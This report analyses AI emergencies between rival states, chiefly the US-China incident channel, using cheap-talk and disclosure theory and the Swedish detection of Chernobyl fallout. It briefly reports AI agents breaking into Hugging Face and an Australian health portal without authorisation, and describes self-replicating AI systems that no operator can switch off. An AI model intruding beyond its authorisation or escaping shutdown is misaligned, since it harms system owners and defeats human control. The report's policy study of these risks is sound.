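# Sorting AI Emergencies by Whether a Warning Can Be Checked and How Far the Hazard Is Shared

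## What is being sorted, and why two questions decide the analysis

An AI emergency is an event that is caused by the development, theft, misuse or malfunction of an AI system and may need a response within hours or days. It can cross a border before diplomats have made contact, and the state that learns of it first may be on bad terms with the state that has to act. One government must then decide whether to send a warning, and the other must decide how to respond to a message from a government it distrusts. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such messages. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, includes work on when words alone can inform a rival and when proof is needed. Which part of that work applies depends on the emergency.

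Suppose a government sends its rival's foreign ministry a message at three in the morning. The message reads, "Eleven hours ago, someone copied our most capable AI model from a company's servers. A criminal gang has the copy, which can break into the software that runs hospital equipment in your country and ours. None of our agencies was involved. The gang is working from a data centre on your territory, and we ask you to disconnect that data centre at once."

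The officials on duty want to know whether the message is true. The data centre might not hold the model at all, and the rival's intelligence service might want its servers shut down for other reasons. The officials also want to know whether the danger reaches them. If the model can attack only a brand of equipment that their own hospitals never bought, the message may be accurate and still give them little reason to cut off a commercial data centre and everyone who depends on it. Because the two questions can have different answers, an analyst needs both answers before choosing a theory of how the receiving state will behave.

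A warning is a message in which one state, the sender, tells another, the receiver, about an AI emergency. The receiver then chooses a response. A claim is one statement inside a warning that can be true or false on its own. The invented message holds at least five claims: that the copying happened, that a gang has the copy, that the model can attack hospital equipment in both countries, that the sender's agencies took no part, and that the gang is working from a certain building. The request to disconnect the data centre is not a claim, because it is neither true nor false, but it shows the receiver what the sender wants. The receiver can send inspectors to the building, but nobody can show it before breakfast that no foreign agency was involved. A single verdict on the whole warning would hide that difference, and a sender can be honest about four claims and lie about the fifth.

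This report sorts four kinds of event. The first is the theft of model weights, the numbers set in training that make up a model. Someone who copies them can run the model without its developer. The second is a self-replicating system loose online, which copies itself from machine to machine and finds its own computing power, so no single operator can switch it off. The third is the discovery by a developer or government tester that a model has a dangerous capability, before anyone has used it. For example, they might find that the model could help to make a pathogen. The fourth is attacks carried out with AI. These include campaigns that people order and unauthorised intrusions by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026, for example, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone's authorisation.

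### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a message that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the receiver before acting. The denial in the invented warning meets all three conditions. A guilty government could type the same sentence just as easily, so the receiver learns nothing from the sentence itself and has to ask what the sender would gain from being believed. A sender that first disconnected its own data centres would give the receiver some evidence, because doing so costs money that a liar might not be willing to pay.

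Cheap talk can still be useful when both states want roughly the same response to a hazard, because the sender then has no motive to mislead. Plain words may convey most of what the receiver needs in that case, but they become less informative as the two states' preferred responses diverge.

Hard evidence is material that a sender can withhold but cannot fake. In the example, it might be a working copy of the attack tool, which the receiver's engineers could test against a hospital pump in their own laboratory. Evidence supports only particular claims, so a successful test would show that the tool works but not who stole what. If the sender could easily produce the tool and does not, the receiver will wonder why, although an innocent sender may not want to give a rival a weapon.

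A warning can fail because the receiver does not believe it, or because the receiver believes it and does not care. Better evidence helps only with disbelief. A sender facing an indifferent rival has to offer something in return for help, or deal with the hazard alone. Whether the hazard is shared also affects how far the sender can be trusted. A sender that would be harmed along with the receiver has little reason to play down a real danger, though it may still exaggerate to get a faster or larger response.

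### The channel between Washington and Beijing

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without one.

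Chinese interest in such a channel is partly practical. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described a fear in Beijing that American firms would build strong cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks open to attack. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing security-studies centre where Xiao is deputy director, adds that, amid deep mistrust, one side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The first worry is about harm reaching China, and the second is that a rival may be unable to verify a claim that an incident was unintended.

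The channel came out of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own on Saturday; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. Both describe a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a standing dialogue on risks and benefits. The American text puts the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text puts it "in November". The American text also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use that term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The name itself matters little, but the two governments gave slightly different accounts of what they had settled days earlier.

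Neither announcement gave much detail. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. More importantly, Berkowitz pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

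US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, gave a fuller account in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he described a direct channel through which each side would alert the other to serious incidents, and a dialogue that would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that "our interests will not always coincide". Guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings are separate jobs for one channel. A shared risk gives the side receiving an alert a reason to care, while a misunderstanding is a mistaken belief, usually about intentions.

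Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing had objected. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper relaying Xinhua's account, reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. On 20 November Bessent announced what he called an important result, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first rule is much broader than the second. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a piece for The Epoch Times.

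The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither the Reuters report nor the Global Times article on the meeting mentions the incident channel, and nothing in the coverage through late November indicates that the channel had opened. The leaders' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

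Bessent's interview also shows why a warning through the channel might arouse suspicion. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that America's best defence was for its laboratories to stay at the frontier. If Washington had alerted Beijing to an AI attack that week and asked it to shut down a Chinese model, an official there would have had good reason to ask whether the alert was genuine or an attempt to gain an advantage in the AI race. The official would have had less reason to doubt an alert that was only about a weakness in China's own power grid.

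### What might count as an incident

Neither government had published a list of triggers by late November 2026, as far as press coverage shows. In comments to AFP, published in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an incident and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as one. He also asked who would be at each end of the line.

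Analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had different expectations. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, gave the example of an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher bar of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that closes a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders to be told quickly about anything that touched nuclear command systems.

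Triolo's trigger would cover many more events than Chan's, because an intrusion may do no damage. It would also cover events that the receiver might know more about than the sender, since the receiver owns the machines. Sisson's division depends on intent, which is often what a sender is least able to prove. Christopher LaRoche described a case of the same difficulty in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, he found it unclear how one government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was in progress. A hotline would let a government send that assurance but would not help the other check it.

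The analysts' list also covers the four kinds of event above unevenly. Intrusions dominate it, probably because the summer's known cases were intrusions. Triolo's trigger closely fits both the Hugging Face break-in and the breach of an Australian health data portal that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent. Wu asks about the stolen model. Nobody in these accounts proposes a call when a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability that has not yet caused harm, although a warning at that stage would leave the most time to act.

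A government can warn another only about emergencies it knows of, and Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese companies do not yet give either government the information that a channel would need. No US federal law or regulation specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents and dangerous capabilities, they write, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. In China the state has wide powers over companies, but several agencies share the oversight, and many of the most experienced specialists work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. Triolo likewise put domestic reporting rules first and an agreed threshold for notification second. A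 rival that sends no warning may therefore be hiding an emergency, but it may also not have heard of it.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose building on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces hold regular talks on safety at sea. In their reading of the precedents, such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The drawback of a narrow scope here is that the two sides must choose which emergencies the channel will cover before either has seen many of them.

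### The procedure

The sorting does not depend on which triggers the two governments finally choose. It has five steps:

1. Split the warning into claims.
2. Grade each claim for checkability. A claim is visible if the receiver can see for itself, provable if the sender can hand over convincing evidence, and unprovable if neither is possible in the time available.
3. Estimate the stakes, meaning how strongly the harm would fall on the sender and on the receiver. A shared hazard would harm both; a one-sided hazard would harm only one of them.
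4. Choose the model. Cheap-talk analysis suits unprovable claims about a hazard that the two states partly share, and theories of disclosure suit claims that the sender can prove. Where the receiver can see for itself, it needs no theory of the sender's honesty.
5. Sort again when the facts change, or when the warning goes to a different state.

These steps quickly separate the three-in-the-morning message into parts. The gang's address is visible because inspectors can drive there. The attack on hospital equipment is provable if the sender is willing to hand over the tool. The denial is unprovable. The stakes depend on what equipment the receiver's hospitals have bought. The receiver can look this up, but the sender may only be guessing.

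By noon the inspectors may have found the servers and the copied model on them. If so, the claim that a gang has a copy, which rested on the sender's word at dawn, can now be checked, while the denial is as hard to check as before. If the sender forwards the same text to a third state whose hospitals use none of the vulnerable equipment, that state can test the same tool and get the same result, but the hazard is one-sided.

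## First question: can a foreign state check the warning?

Most warnings about AI emergencies can be split in much the same way as the three-in-the-morning message. They tend to make up to five claims: that the event happened, what caused it, how severe it is, whether anyone intended it, and whether it is contained. An analyst should keep splitting until each claim could be false while the others are true. For example, "A gang stole our model and is using it against hospitals" should be split further into the theft and the attacks, since a gang could hold the model for weeks before using it.

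Each piece of the warning gets its own grade, since evidence for one may have no bearing on another. Severity often needs to be split into harm in the sender's country and harm in the receiver's, since a receiver can measure damage at home but may know nothing about damage abroad. Containment is hard to check because it means that nothing more is spreading, and a receiver can't confirm that by looking in one place.

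A state that receives a warning can check it in four ways. It can investigate for itself, examine material the sender hands over, rely on a third-party inspector, or wait and see whether later events fit the warning. The estimates below are rough, and the time a check takes depends heavily on what the two states prepared beforehand.

| Route | Cost | Time | How a dishonest sender could fake the result |
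|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver looks for itself | Instruments and staff, ready beforehand | Minutes to hours | Plant misleading traces, if the hazard is digital |
| The sender hands over evidence | The sender's secrets | Minutes to weeks | Forge or select records that it alone controls |
| A third party inspects | Access to sensitive sites | Days or weeks, unless inspectors are already there | Clear the site first, or show the wrong one |
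| The receiver waits | Whatever harm the hazard does meanwhile | Days to years | Stage the event it predicted |

### What Sweden could see of Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 local time on Saturday 26 April 1986. Moscow did not warn its neighbours, and the wind carried radioactive material towards the Nordic countries. *Tjernobyl 20 år* (2006), an anniversary issue of the Swedish radiation protection institute's magazine Strålskyddsnytt, follows the discovery of the release hour by hour.

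Just after seven on Monday 28 April, the chemist Clifford Robinson set off a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm. His shoes triggered the alarm, though he had never worn them in a controlled part of the plant. A second monitor also sounded. Staff found nothing unusual inside the buildings but measured raised radiation levels outdoors. At about ten the plant told the radiation protection institute, SSI, which called in the defence research institute, FOA, at 12:15. By then Forsmark had found a mixture of substances on the ground that resembled a reactor release between 10 and 48 hours old.

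FOA used seven stations that drew air through filters to watch for nuclear weapons tests. One of its scientists, Ingemar Vintersved, had that morning collected the filter that hung in Stockholm over the weekend. He put it on a gamma spectrometer, which identifies radioactive substances by the energy of their gamma rays, and within a minute he saw more fission products than he had ever seen before. To learn whether they came from a bomb or a reactor, the FOA staff looked for caesium-134, which forms in reactor fuel but hardly at all in a nuclear explosion, and found it.

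The amounts kept rising. A filter that ran in Stockholm from 07:10 to the afternoon showed that iodine-131 had increased tenfold and caesium-137 two-hundredfold. At Erken, north of Stockholm, background radiation went from 117 nanosieverts per hour on Sunday to 154 on Monday, an increase of about a third. (The sievert is the unit of radiation dose.)

Finding the source was harder. Meteorologists calculated where Monday's air had come from. SSI's August 1986 report, *Chernobyl*, records that by about 13:00 the calculation had excluded every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites as candidates: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. According to Jensen and Lindhe, in *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania because it is much closer to Sweden. Pilots also took samples at heights up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out the remote possibility that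 a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen out of orbit. Moscow confirmed the accident shortly after 19:00, about twelve hours after Robinson's shoes set off the alarm.

So on the first day Sweden could establish that a reactor somewhere to the east had released a great deal of radioactive material. Its instruments could not identify the plant, nor could they show why the reactor failed or that nobody had meant to destroy it. The operators had run it outside its permitted limits for hours, during a test of whether the turbine could supply electricity after a power failure.

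The Swedes could judge the severity of the fallout that reached them, but not conditions at the plant itself. *Initial observations of fallout from the reactor accident at Chernobyl* (Devell, Tovedal and Bergström, 1986) concluded that doses from the fallout would be small compared with those from natural sources such as radon in buildings. Even within Sweden, the Geological Survey's crews needed a week of flights to produce a first hand-drawn map, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*.

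Air measurements in Stockholm were misleading about whether the release had been contained. Concentrations peaked at about 21:00 on Monday and then fell, which made it look as though the worst was over. But the reactor went on releasing material for ten days, and another cloud reached southern Sweden in May.

All this depended on money Sweden had spent long before. SSI had kept 25 gamma radiation stations since the era of weapons tests around 1960, and in 1986 it was planning to close them. The station on the island of Gotland had been taken down during a move and never reinstalled. The instruments also helped only if someone read them. When the cloud reached the island of Öland on Sunday, a pen recorded the rising level on a paper chart, but no alarm reached SSI. Snihs (1996), in *Contamination and Radiation Exposure*, put the resulting delay at more than 12 hours. In Finland, a civil service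 strike left Sunday's readings unread until Monday morning.

A receiver can also misread its own instruments. Shortly after 17:00 on Monday a defence official on Gotland reported 150 microsieverts per hour, about a thousand times the normal level. The smallest division on his instrument's scale was about 100 microsieverts per hour, so he could easily have misread it. FOA flew better detectors to the island and found roughly the same level as in Stockholm. Officials then concluded that Gotland had been only lightly affected, which was also wrong. A reconstruction in 1996 put the centre of the cloud over the south of the island, where the sampling aircraft had not flown.

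Nobody was trying to deceive the Swedish detectors, and doing so would have been difficult. Evidence on computer networks is easier to fake, because an intruder can use another group's code or route an attack through machines in a third country. An AI emergency most closely resembles Chernobyl when it leaves evidence on the receiver's own machines, as an intrusion does. When a thief copies model weights, the original file stays where it was and the receiver's instruments may register nothing, so the receiver has to turn to the sender to check the claim.

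### Evidence the sender can hand over

Computer security has several tools that can supply hard evidence, or something close to it, for some claims.

The most direct evidence is a sample of the malicious program. The receiver's engineers run it on an isolated machine and watch what it does, which might take hours for a crude program and weeks for a well-disguised one. The sender can't exaggerate the result, but like the hospital-pump test, this one doesn't show where the program came from. Security companies and government agencies already exchange samples routinely.

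Another tool is the hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one letter gives a completely different one, and for modern functions nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a string. A sender can therefore commit itself to evidence before showing it. It picks a long random number r, joins it to the file m, and publishes

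c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. Weeks later, perhaps after hospitals have repaired the weakness, the sender hands over r and m. The receiver computes the hash again. If the result equals c, the sender held that exact file when it published c. The random number matters when m is easy to guess. Without it, a receiver who suspected that m was one of twenty names could hash all twenty and see which one matched.

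A commitment can show that a file existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true. The receiver also cannot use the published string to check the warning during the emergency. A sender could publish commitments to fifty different stories and later open only the one that best matched events, so the receiver should insist on a single commitment for each warning.

Hashes can be used faster if the sender leaves out the random number. If it sends the hash of the malicious program, hospital technicians can search their machines for a file with the same hash. If it sends the hash of the stolen weights, inspectors at the data centre can compare it with the hashes of files on the gang's servers. A match is strong evidence that the gang has the model, but the inspectors' government would then have a copy too, which may make the sender hesitate. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence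 that the gang doesn't have the model, because retraining or compressing it even slightly changes its hash.

Logs are records that computers keep of events such as logins and file transfers. In a signed log, the machine stamps each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered the entry since. If every entry also contains the hash of the one before it, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. However, a government that controls the machine also controls the secret key, so it can write a false log from the start and sign it correctly. Publishing hashes regularly limits this. If a company publishes its latest hash every hour, it cannot rewrite last Tuesday's entries after a theft, because the new entries would not produce the hash it published then. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch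 false certificates for websites.

The machine may still have recorded something false in the first place, and attested hardware is an attempt to address this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, the chip uses the key to sign a report of which software it is running, and a distant party checks the signature. Chip makers already sell this technology, along with a related feature called confidential computing, which keeps programs and data encrypted while the chip works on them so that even the machine's owner cannot read them.

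Using these features to reassure a rival government is only a proposal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that chips may be able to log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. It also proposes that physically secured processors, separate from the AI chips, check a data centre's declared work, for example by trying to reproduce it. Sensors such as power meters would estimate the site's total computing, and a gap between that total and the declared work would suggest undeclared work.

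*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would attest their own location. Nobody would need to enter the building, and the chips might reveal only a general area. The main danger is that someone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The scheme also relies on a secure supply chain, so a state checking the chips has to trust their manufacturer, which in a dispute between Washington and Beijing would often be an American company. The equipment also has to be in place before a warning arrives.

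The sender can also let the receiver test a dangerous model without giving away its weights. The receiver's experts send questions, the model runs on the developer's machines, and only the answers come back. Government testing institutes already work with developers in roughly this way. The method is weaker between rivals, because the testers can't tell what is producing the answers. A government that wanted to exaggerate a danger could pass the questions to human experts, and one that wanted to hide a danger could substitute a weaker model. An attested chip that reported the hash of the weights it had loaded would fix much of this problem. Confidential computing could also hide the questions from the developer, which matters when the questions reveal what a government knows about weapons. The components exist, but a test that combines them between rival governments is still only an idea.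 The comparison of testing methods that Bessent expects would be much more modest, since neither side would have to give the other access to a model.

### Inspectors and waiting

A third-party inspector can see things that the sender would never show a rival directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, because this needs no new technology, though governments would have to let them in. In an emergency, the delay is the larger problem, because negotiating entry gives the host several days to clear a building. An inspector already on site with cameras running could report the same night.

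A third party can sometimes check a warning without travelling. During the Forsmark alarm, Lars Wahlström, the plant's head of radiation protection, telephoned colleagues in Finland and at two other Swedish nuclear sites, and all of them had abnormal readings. SSI heard the same from Denmark. The Finns and Danes had no reason to protect Forsmark's reputation, and their answers took a few hours. After an AI emergency, a security company or cloud provider in a third country might have seen the same malicious program on its own customers' machines, and could confirm that much by telephone.

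Finding an inspector whom both sides trust takes much longer. The Option Space, a newsletter, attributes the quick agreement on nuclear accident treaties after Chernobyl partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency had spent decades building a network of experts that both Cold War blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member. An inspector of AI systems would need similar trust from Washington and Beijing, and neither government is likely to trust the other's testing institute that much.

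Waiting requires no inspector and no cooperation from the sender. Sweden slowly learned more about the severity of the Chernobyl accident this way. According to The Option Space, Soviet leaders first played the accident down and disclosed its full extent only on 25 August, almost four months after the explosion.

Waiting to see whether a warning comes true works badly when the warning asks the receiver to prevent something. Suppose the receiver disconnects the data centre and no hospital comes under attack. The disconnection may have prevented an attack, or the warning may have been false. If the receiver does nothing and an attack follows, it learns that the warning was accurate only after its hospitals have been attacked, and it still can't be sure that the sender did not stage the attack. Later events are therefore mainly useful for judging the next warning from the same government.

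### Tests for the three grades

A grade needs a deadline. Let T be the latest time at which the receiver can still do something useful about the hazard.

- A claim is visible if the receiver's own people and instruments could settle it before T without help from the sender.
- It is provable if the sender could hand over, before T, material that it could not have produced had the claim been false, and if the receiver could examine that material in time.
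- It is unprovable if it passes neither test.

For the middle grade, the practical question is what a liar could have sent by the deadline, and the answer is usually a matter of degree. Let L be the probability of receiving the material if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. After seeing the material, the receiver multiplies its earlier odds on the claim by L to get its new odds.

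Suppose officials first think there is a 20 per cent chance that a gang has the model, or odds of 1 to 4. The sender then supplies a signed log. An honest sender would certainly have such a log, and the officials think a dishonest one would have a 10 per cent chance of forging it in time. L is then 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so the odds become 10 to 4 and the probability rises to about 71 per cent. If the sender instead offers only a bare assertion, and a liar would make it as readily as an honest government, L is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. Hard evidence in the strict sense cannot be faked, so it settles the claim.

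The threshold depends on what the sender wants done. A probability of 71 per cent may justify blocking a few internet addresses overnight but be too low to justify shutting a commercial data centre. Writing the estimate beside the grade is useful because game theory has separate models for claims that a receiver can check only in part.

### Hard cases

Claims that nothing happened are the hardest to check, because one sample can prove that a malicious program exists, but finding a thousand clean servers doesn't prove that the next one is clean. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that ruling out undeclared large-scale computing requires accounting for the use of every known AI data centre and making sure that nobody has hidden centres or large scattered collections of chips. It recommends several overlapping layers of checks so that no single one has to be perfect. Hidden sites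 are a serious problem because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, anyone breaking a ban on large training runs would probably do so covertly, for instance by spreading the work over many places.

A narrow denial can still be proved. Forsmark's staff had to show that none of the plant's three reactors was leaking. In an account published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, Wahlström recalled telling colleagues "I want evidence" and said staff even checked inside the chimney. They had a short list of places to search, and readings from elsewhere pointed to another cause. The denial in the invented warning has neither advantage. A government will not open all its agencies and contractors to a rival, and finding the gang would not rule out that an agency had paid it.

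Sometimes the sender has proof but does not want to share it, as when the proof is an attack tool that a rival could use. A log may also be sensitive, because it can show how a company monitors its network. The analyst should grade such a claim provable and note the risk of disclosing the proof. Commitments and sealed tests can reduce that risk. So can showing the material to a trusted third party, but the receiver must then believe that party's report.

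Proof may also arrive after the receiver has to act. Gunnar Bengtsson, who was head of SSI in 1986, later discussed whether his institute should have told people on Gotland to stay indoors. He called the question nearly theoretical, since the largest doses there came as the first cloud passed, before anyone knew about it. On a strict reading of the tests, a claim is unprovable for a given decision if the proof comes after T, however good the proof is. The proof may still arrive in time for other decisions. SSI first mapped the fallout and advised people to avoid taking in radioactive substances unnecessarily, then later set limits for food. A government that receives an AI warning can also act in stages. It could take hospital equipment off the internet for one night while engineers test the sample, and wait for their results before deciding whether to shut down the data centre.

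Finally, the receiver may not have the skill to judge the evidence. FOA could tell reactor fallout from bomb fallout because it had a spectrometer and people who knew to look for caesium-134. A country without them would have known only that there was radioactivity on the ground. Few governments employ people who can tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, so a dishonest sender could supply an impressive technical file that nobody in the receiving ministry can fault. The same evidence may therefore prove a claim to one state but not to another. A receiver can borrow experts if it arranges this before it needs them.

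### The commonest grading error

The most common mistake is to grade the whole event instead of each claim in the warning. An analyst decides that intrusions are visible and thefts are unprovable, then applies that label to everything the warning says. Officials who find the malicious program on their machines, where the warning state told them to look, may then believe its denial of responsibility too, although finding the program is no evidence of who planted it. Officials who can't check the denial may instead reject the whole warning, including a working sample of the program that they could have tested.

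Forsmark's staff made a similar mistake on 28 April 1986, although nobody was lying to them. Their monitors correctly detected radioactive material, but the staff misidentified its source. Snihs (1986) told the International Atomic Energy Agency that autumn, in *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*, that there was no technical sign of an accident at the station, but staff acted as if there had been one. At 10:30 local radio told listeners to stay indoors. At 11:00 the plant ordered nonessential personnel to leave, and about 800 people had reached the screening station by noon. According to the Laka Foundation's timeline, managers also prepared to shut down the reactors and planned to cut electricity sales to Norway by 500 megawatts.

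The precautions may well have been right, since a leak at Forsmark was the most urgent possibility. But the release was evident from seven in the morning, while its cause remained uncertain until early afternoon.

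## Second question: how far is the hazard shared?

Once each claim in a warning has its grade, the analyst has to estimate whom the hazard would hurt. A hazard is shared when it would harm both the sender and the receiver of the warning. This is different from crossing a border, which happens when something such as radioactive dust, a malicious program or an intruder's commands passes from one state's territory into another's. If a factory poisons a river just above a frontier, the pollution crosses the border but harms only the country downstream. If power companies in two countries use the same AI system to balance their grids, and the system fails whenever demand jumps, both countries face blackouts although nothing passes between them. The first country to have a blackout could give the other a useful warning.

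### Four patterns of harm

A hazard can harm the sender alone. For example, a gang in the receiver's territory might use an AI model to attack hospitals only in the sender's country. All the gang's commands cross the border, but the receiver loses nothing by letting the attack continue.

Harm can also fall on the receiver alone. Government testers in the sender's country might find that a model can take control of a make of railway signal that only the receiver uses. The sender might still warn the receiver, because a treaty requires a warning or because it expects to be blamed if someone later uses the model to attack the signals. Or it might say nothing and keep the discovery for use in a conflict.

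A self-replicating system that took over computers in both countries would be a shared hazard, even if it harmed one country more than the other. Chernobyl contaminated Sweden but did far more damage in the Soviet Union. A self-replicating system would likewise do more damage in the country with more unprotected machines.

Finally, the harm may fall only on third countries. Thieves might copy a model from a company in the sender's country and use it to empty bank accounts in a small state that has few dealings with either government. If the thieves rent servers in the receiver's territory, the receiver may be the only government that can stop them, though neither it nor the sender has lost anything and the small state is not on the call. Indirect harm still counts as a stake. The receiver has a small stake if its banks have lent heavily to the small state, or if its government cares what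 happens there.

### An illustrative model

A simple model makes these patterns easier to compare. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real emergency.

Let θ be the severity of the hazard, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as anyone fears). The receiver chooses a response x, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means the strongest step under discussion, such as disconnecting every data centre that the sender has named. Write r for the receiver's stake and s for the sender's. Suppose each unit of response spares the receiver harm worth rθ, and the whole response costs it x²/2, so that the early steps are cheap and the later ones increasingly expensive. The receiver's net benefit is

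rθx − x²/2.

One more small unit of response adds rθ to the receiver's payoff and subtracts x, so the receiver does best by stopping when x equals rθ. With a stake r of 0.5 and a severity θ of 0.6, its best response is 0.3. A receiver that doesn't know the severity uses its average estimate instead, so a warning about severity can change the response only by changing that estimate.

The sender may have a larger or smaller stake than the receiver. It may also gain or lose from the response itself, whether or not the hazard is real. The rivalry gain, g, is what the sender gains from each extra unit of response, whatever the truth. If the response costs the sender as much as it costs the receiver, the sender's net benefit is

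sθx + gx − x²/2,

and the response it wants is sθ + g.

The assumption about cost matters because a sender that bore only half the cost would want twice the response, 2(sθ + g). A sender that bore none of it, and gained anything from the response, would want as much as it could get. The receiver should therefore consider what the request would cost the government making it.

The bias, b, is the gap between the response the sender wants and the response that is best for the receiver:

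b = (sθ + g) − rθ = (s − r)θ + g.

When the two stakes are equal, the bias is g at every severity. So unless g is zero, the sender has a motive to mislead even when the hazard is perfectly shared.

When the stakes differ, the bias changes with severity and can reverse direction. Suppose the receiver has a stake of 0.9, and the sender has a stake of 0.3 and a rivalry gain of 0.3. At a severity of 0.2, the receiver's best response is 0.18, but the sender wants 0.36. At 0.5, they agree on 0.45. At 0.8, the receiver's best response is 0.72, but the sender wants only 0.54. This sender would like to exaggerate mild dangers and play down severe ones. A receiver that had caught it exaggerating before, and so discounted all its warnings, would underreact to the worst emergencies.

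### When one stake is zero

If r is 0, the receiver's best response is 0 at every severity, so neither words nor proof about the severity will move it.

The sender can then try to show that the receiver's stake is not really zero, for example by pointing out that the receiver's hospitals bought the vulnerable equipment under another brand name. The receiver can check this claim about r in its own purchasing records. Alternatively, the sender can offer a benefit in return for help. If the benefit is worth p for each unit of response, the receiver's best response becomes rθ + p, which is just p when r is 0. The amount of help then depends only on p, so a sender that needs more help in a worse emergency has to offer a larger p.

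If s is 0, the sender wants response g whether the danger is trivial or catastrophic. The government that found the weakness in the railway signals would want the same response whether the weakness could delay one train or stop them all. It will use whichever words bring the response closest to g, so the receiver learns nothing about the danger from the message and ignores it. Game theorists call this outcome babbling.

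There is an exception when the sender is indifferent between the responses its messages would bring. Suppose the receiver's stake is 1, it thinks every severity equally likely, and the sender can say only "mild" or "grave". If the receiver trusts the sender to say "mild" below a severity of 0.5 and "grave" above it, it will respond with 0.25 to "mild" and 0.75 to "grave". A sender with a g of 0.5 is equally unhappy with both responses, so it loses nothing by being honest, but a sender with a g of 0.6 would say "grave" every time. The receiver can rarely know g that precisely, so it shouldn't count on this kind of honesty.

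When the harm falls only on third countries and both stakes are zero, the sender still wants g and the receiver's best response is still 0. Any interest the sender shows then comes from rivalry or from a stake the analyst has overlooked.

### What pushes the rivalry gain up or down

The rivalry gain is above zero when a stronger response would help the sender against the receiver. A data centre that hosts a criminal gang may also host the training of the receiver's best AI models, so closing it would set the receiver back. An investigation might expose how the receiver's networks work. A warning that blames a third state might damage that state's relations with the receiver, which could benefit the sender.

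The value of g falls below zero when a stronger response would hurt the sender. A receiver that learns of a stolen model might ban the sender's AI products, demand access to its laboratories, or start a crash programme to build an equally dangerous model. Such a sender will play the hazard down, and may say nothing about milder cases. With both stakes at 0.8 and a g of −0.3, the sender would prefer no response to any hazard with a severity below 0.375, although the receiver would want to act on every one of them.

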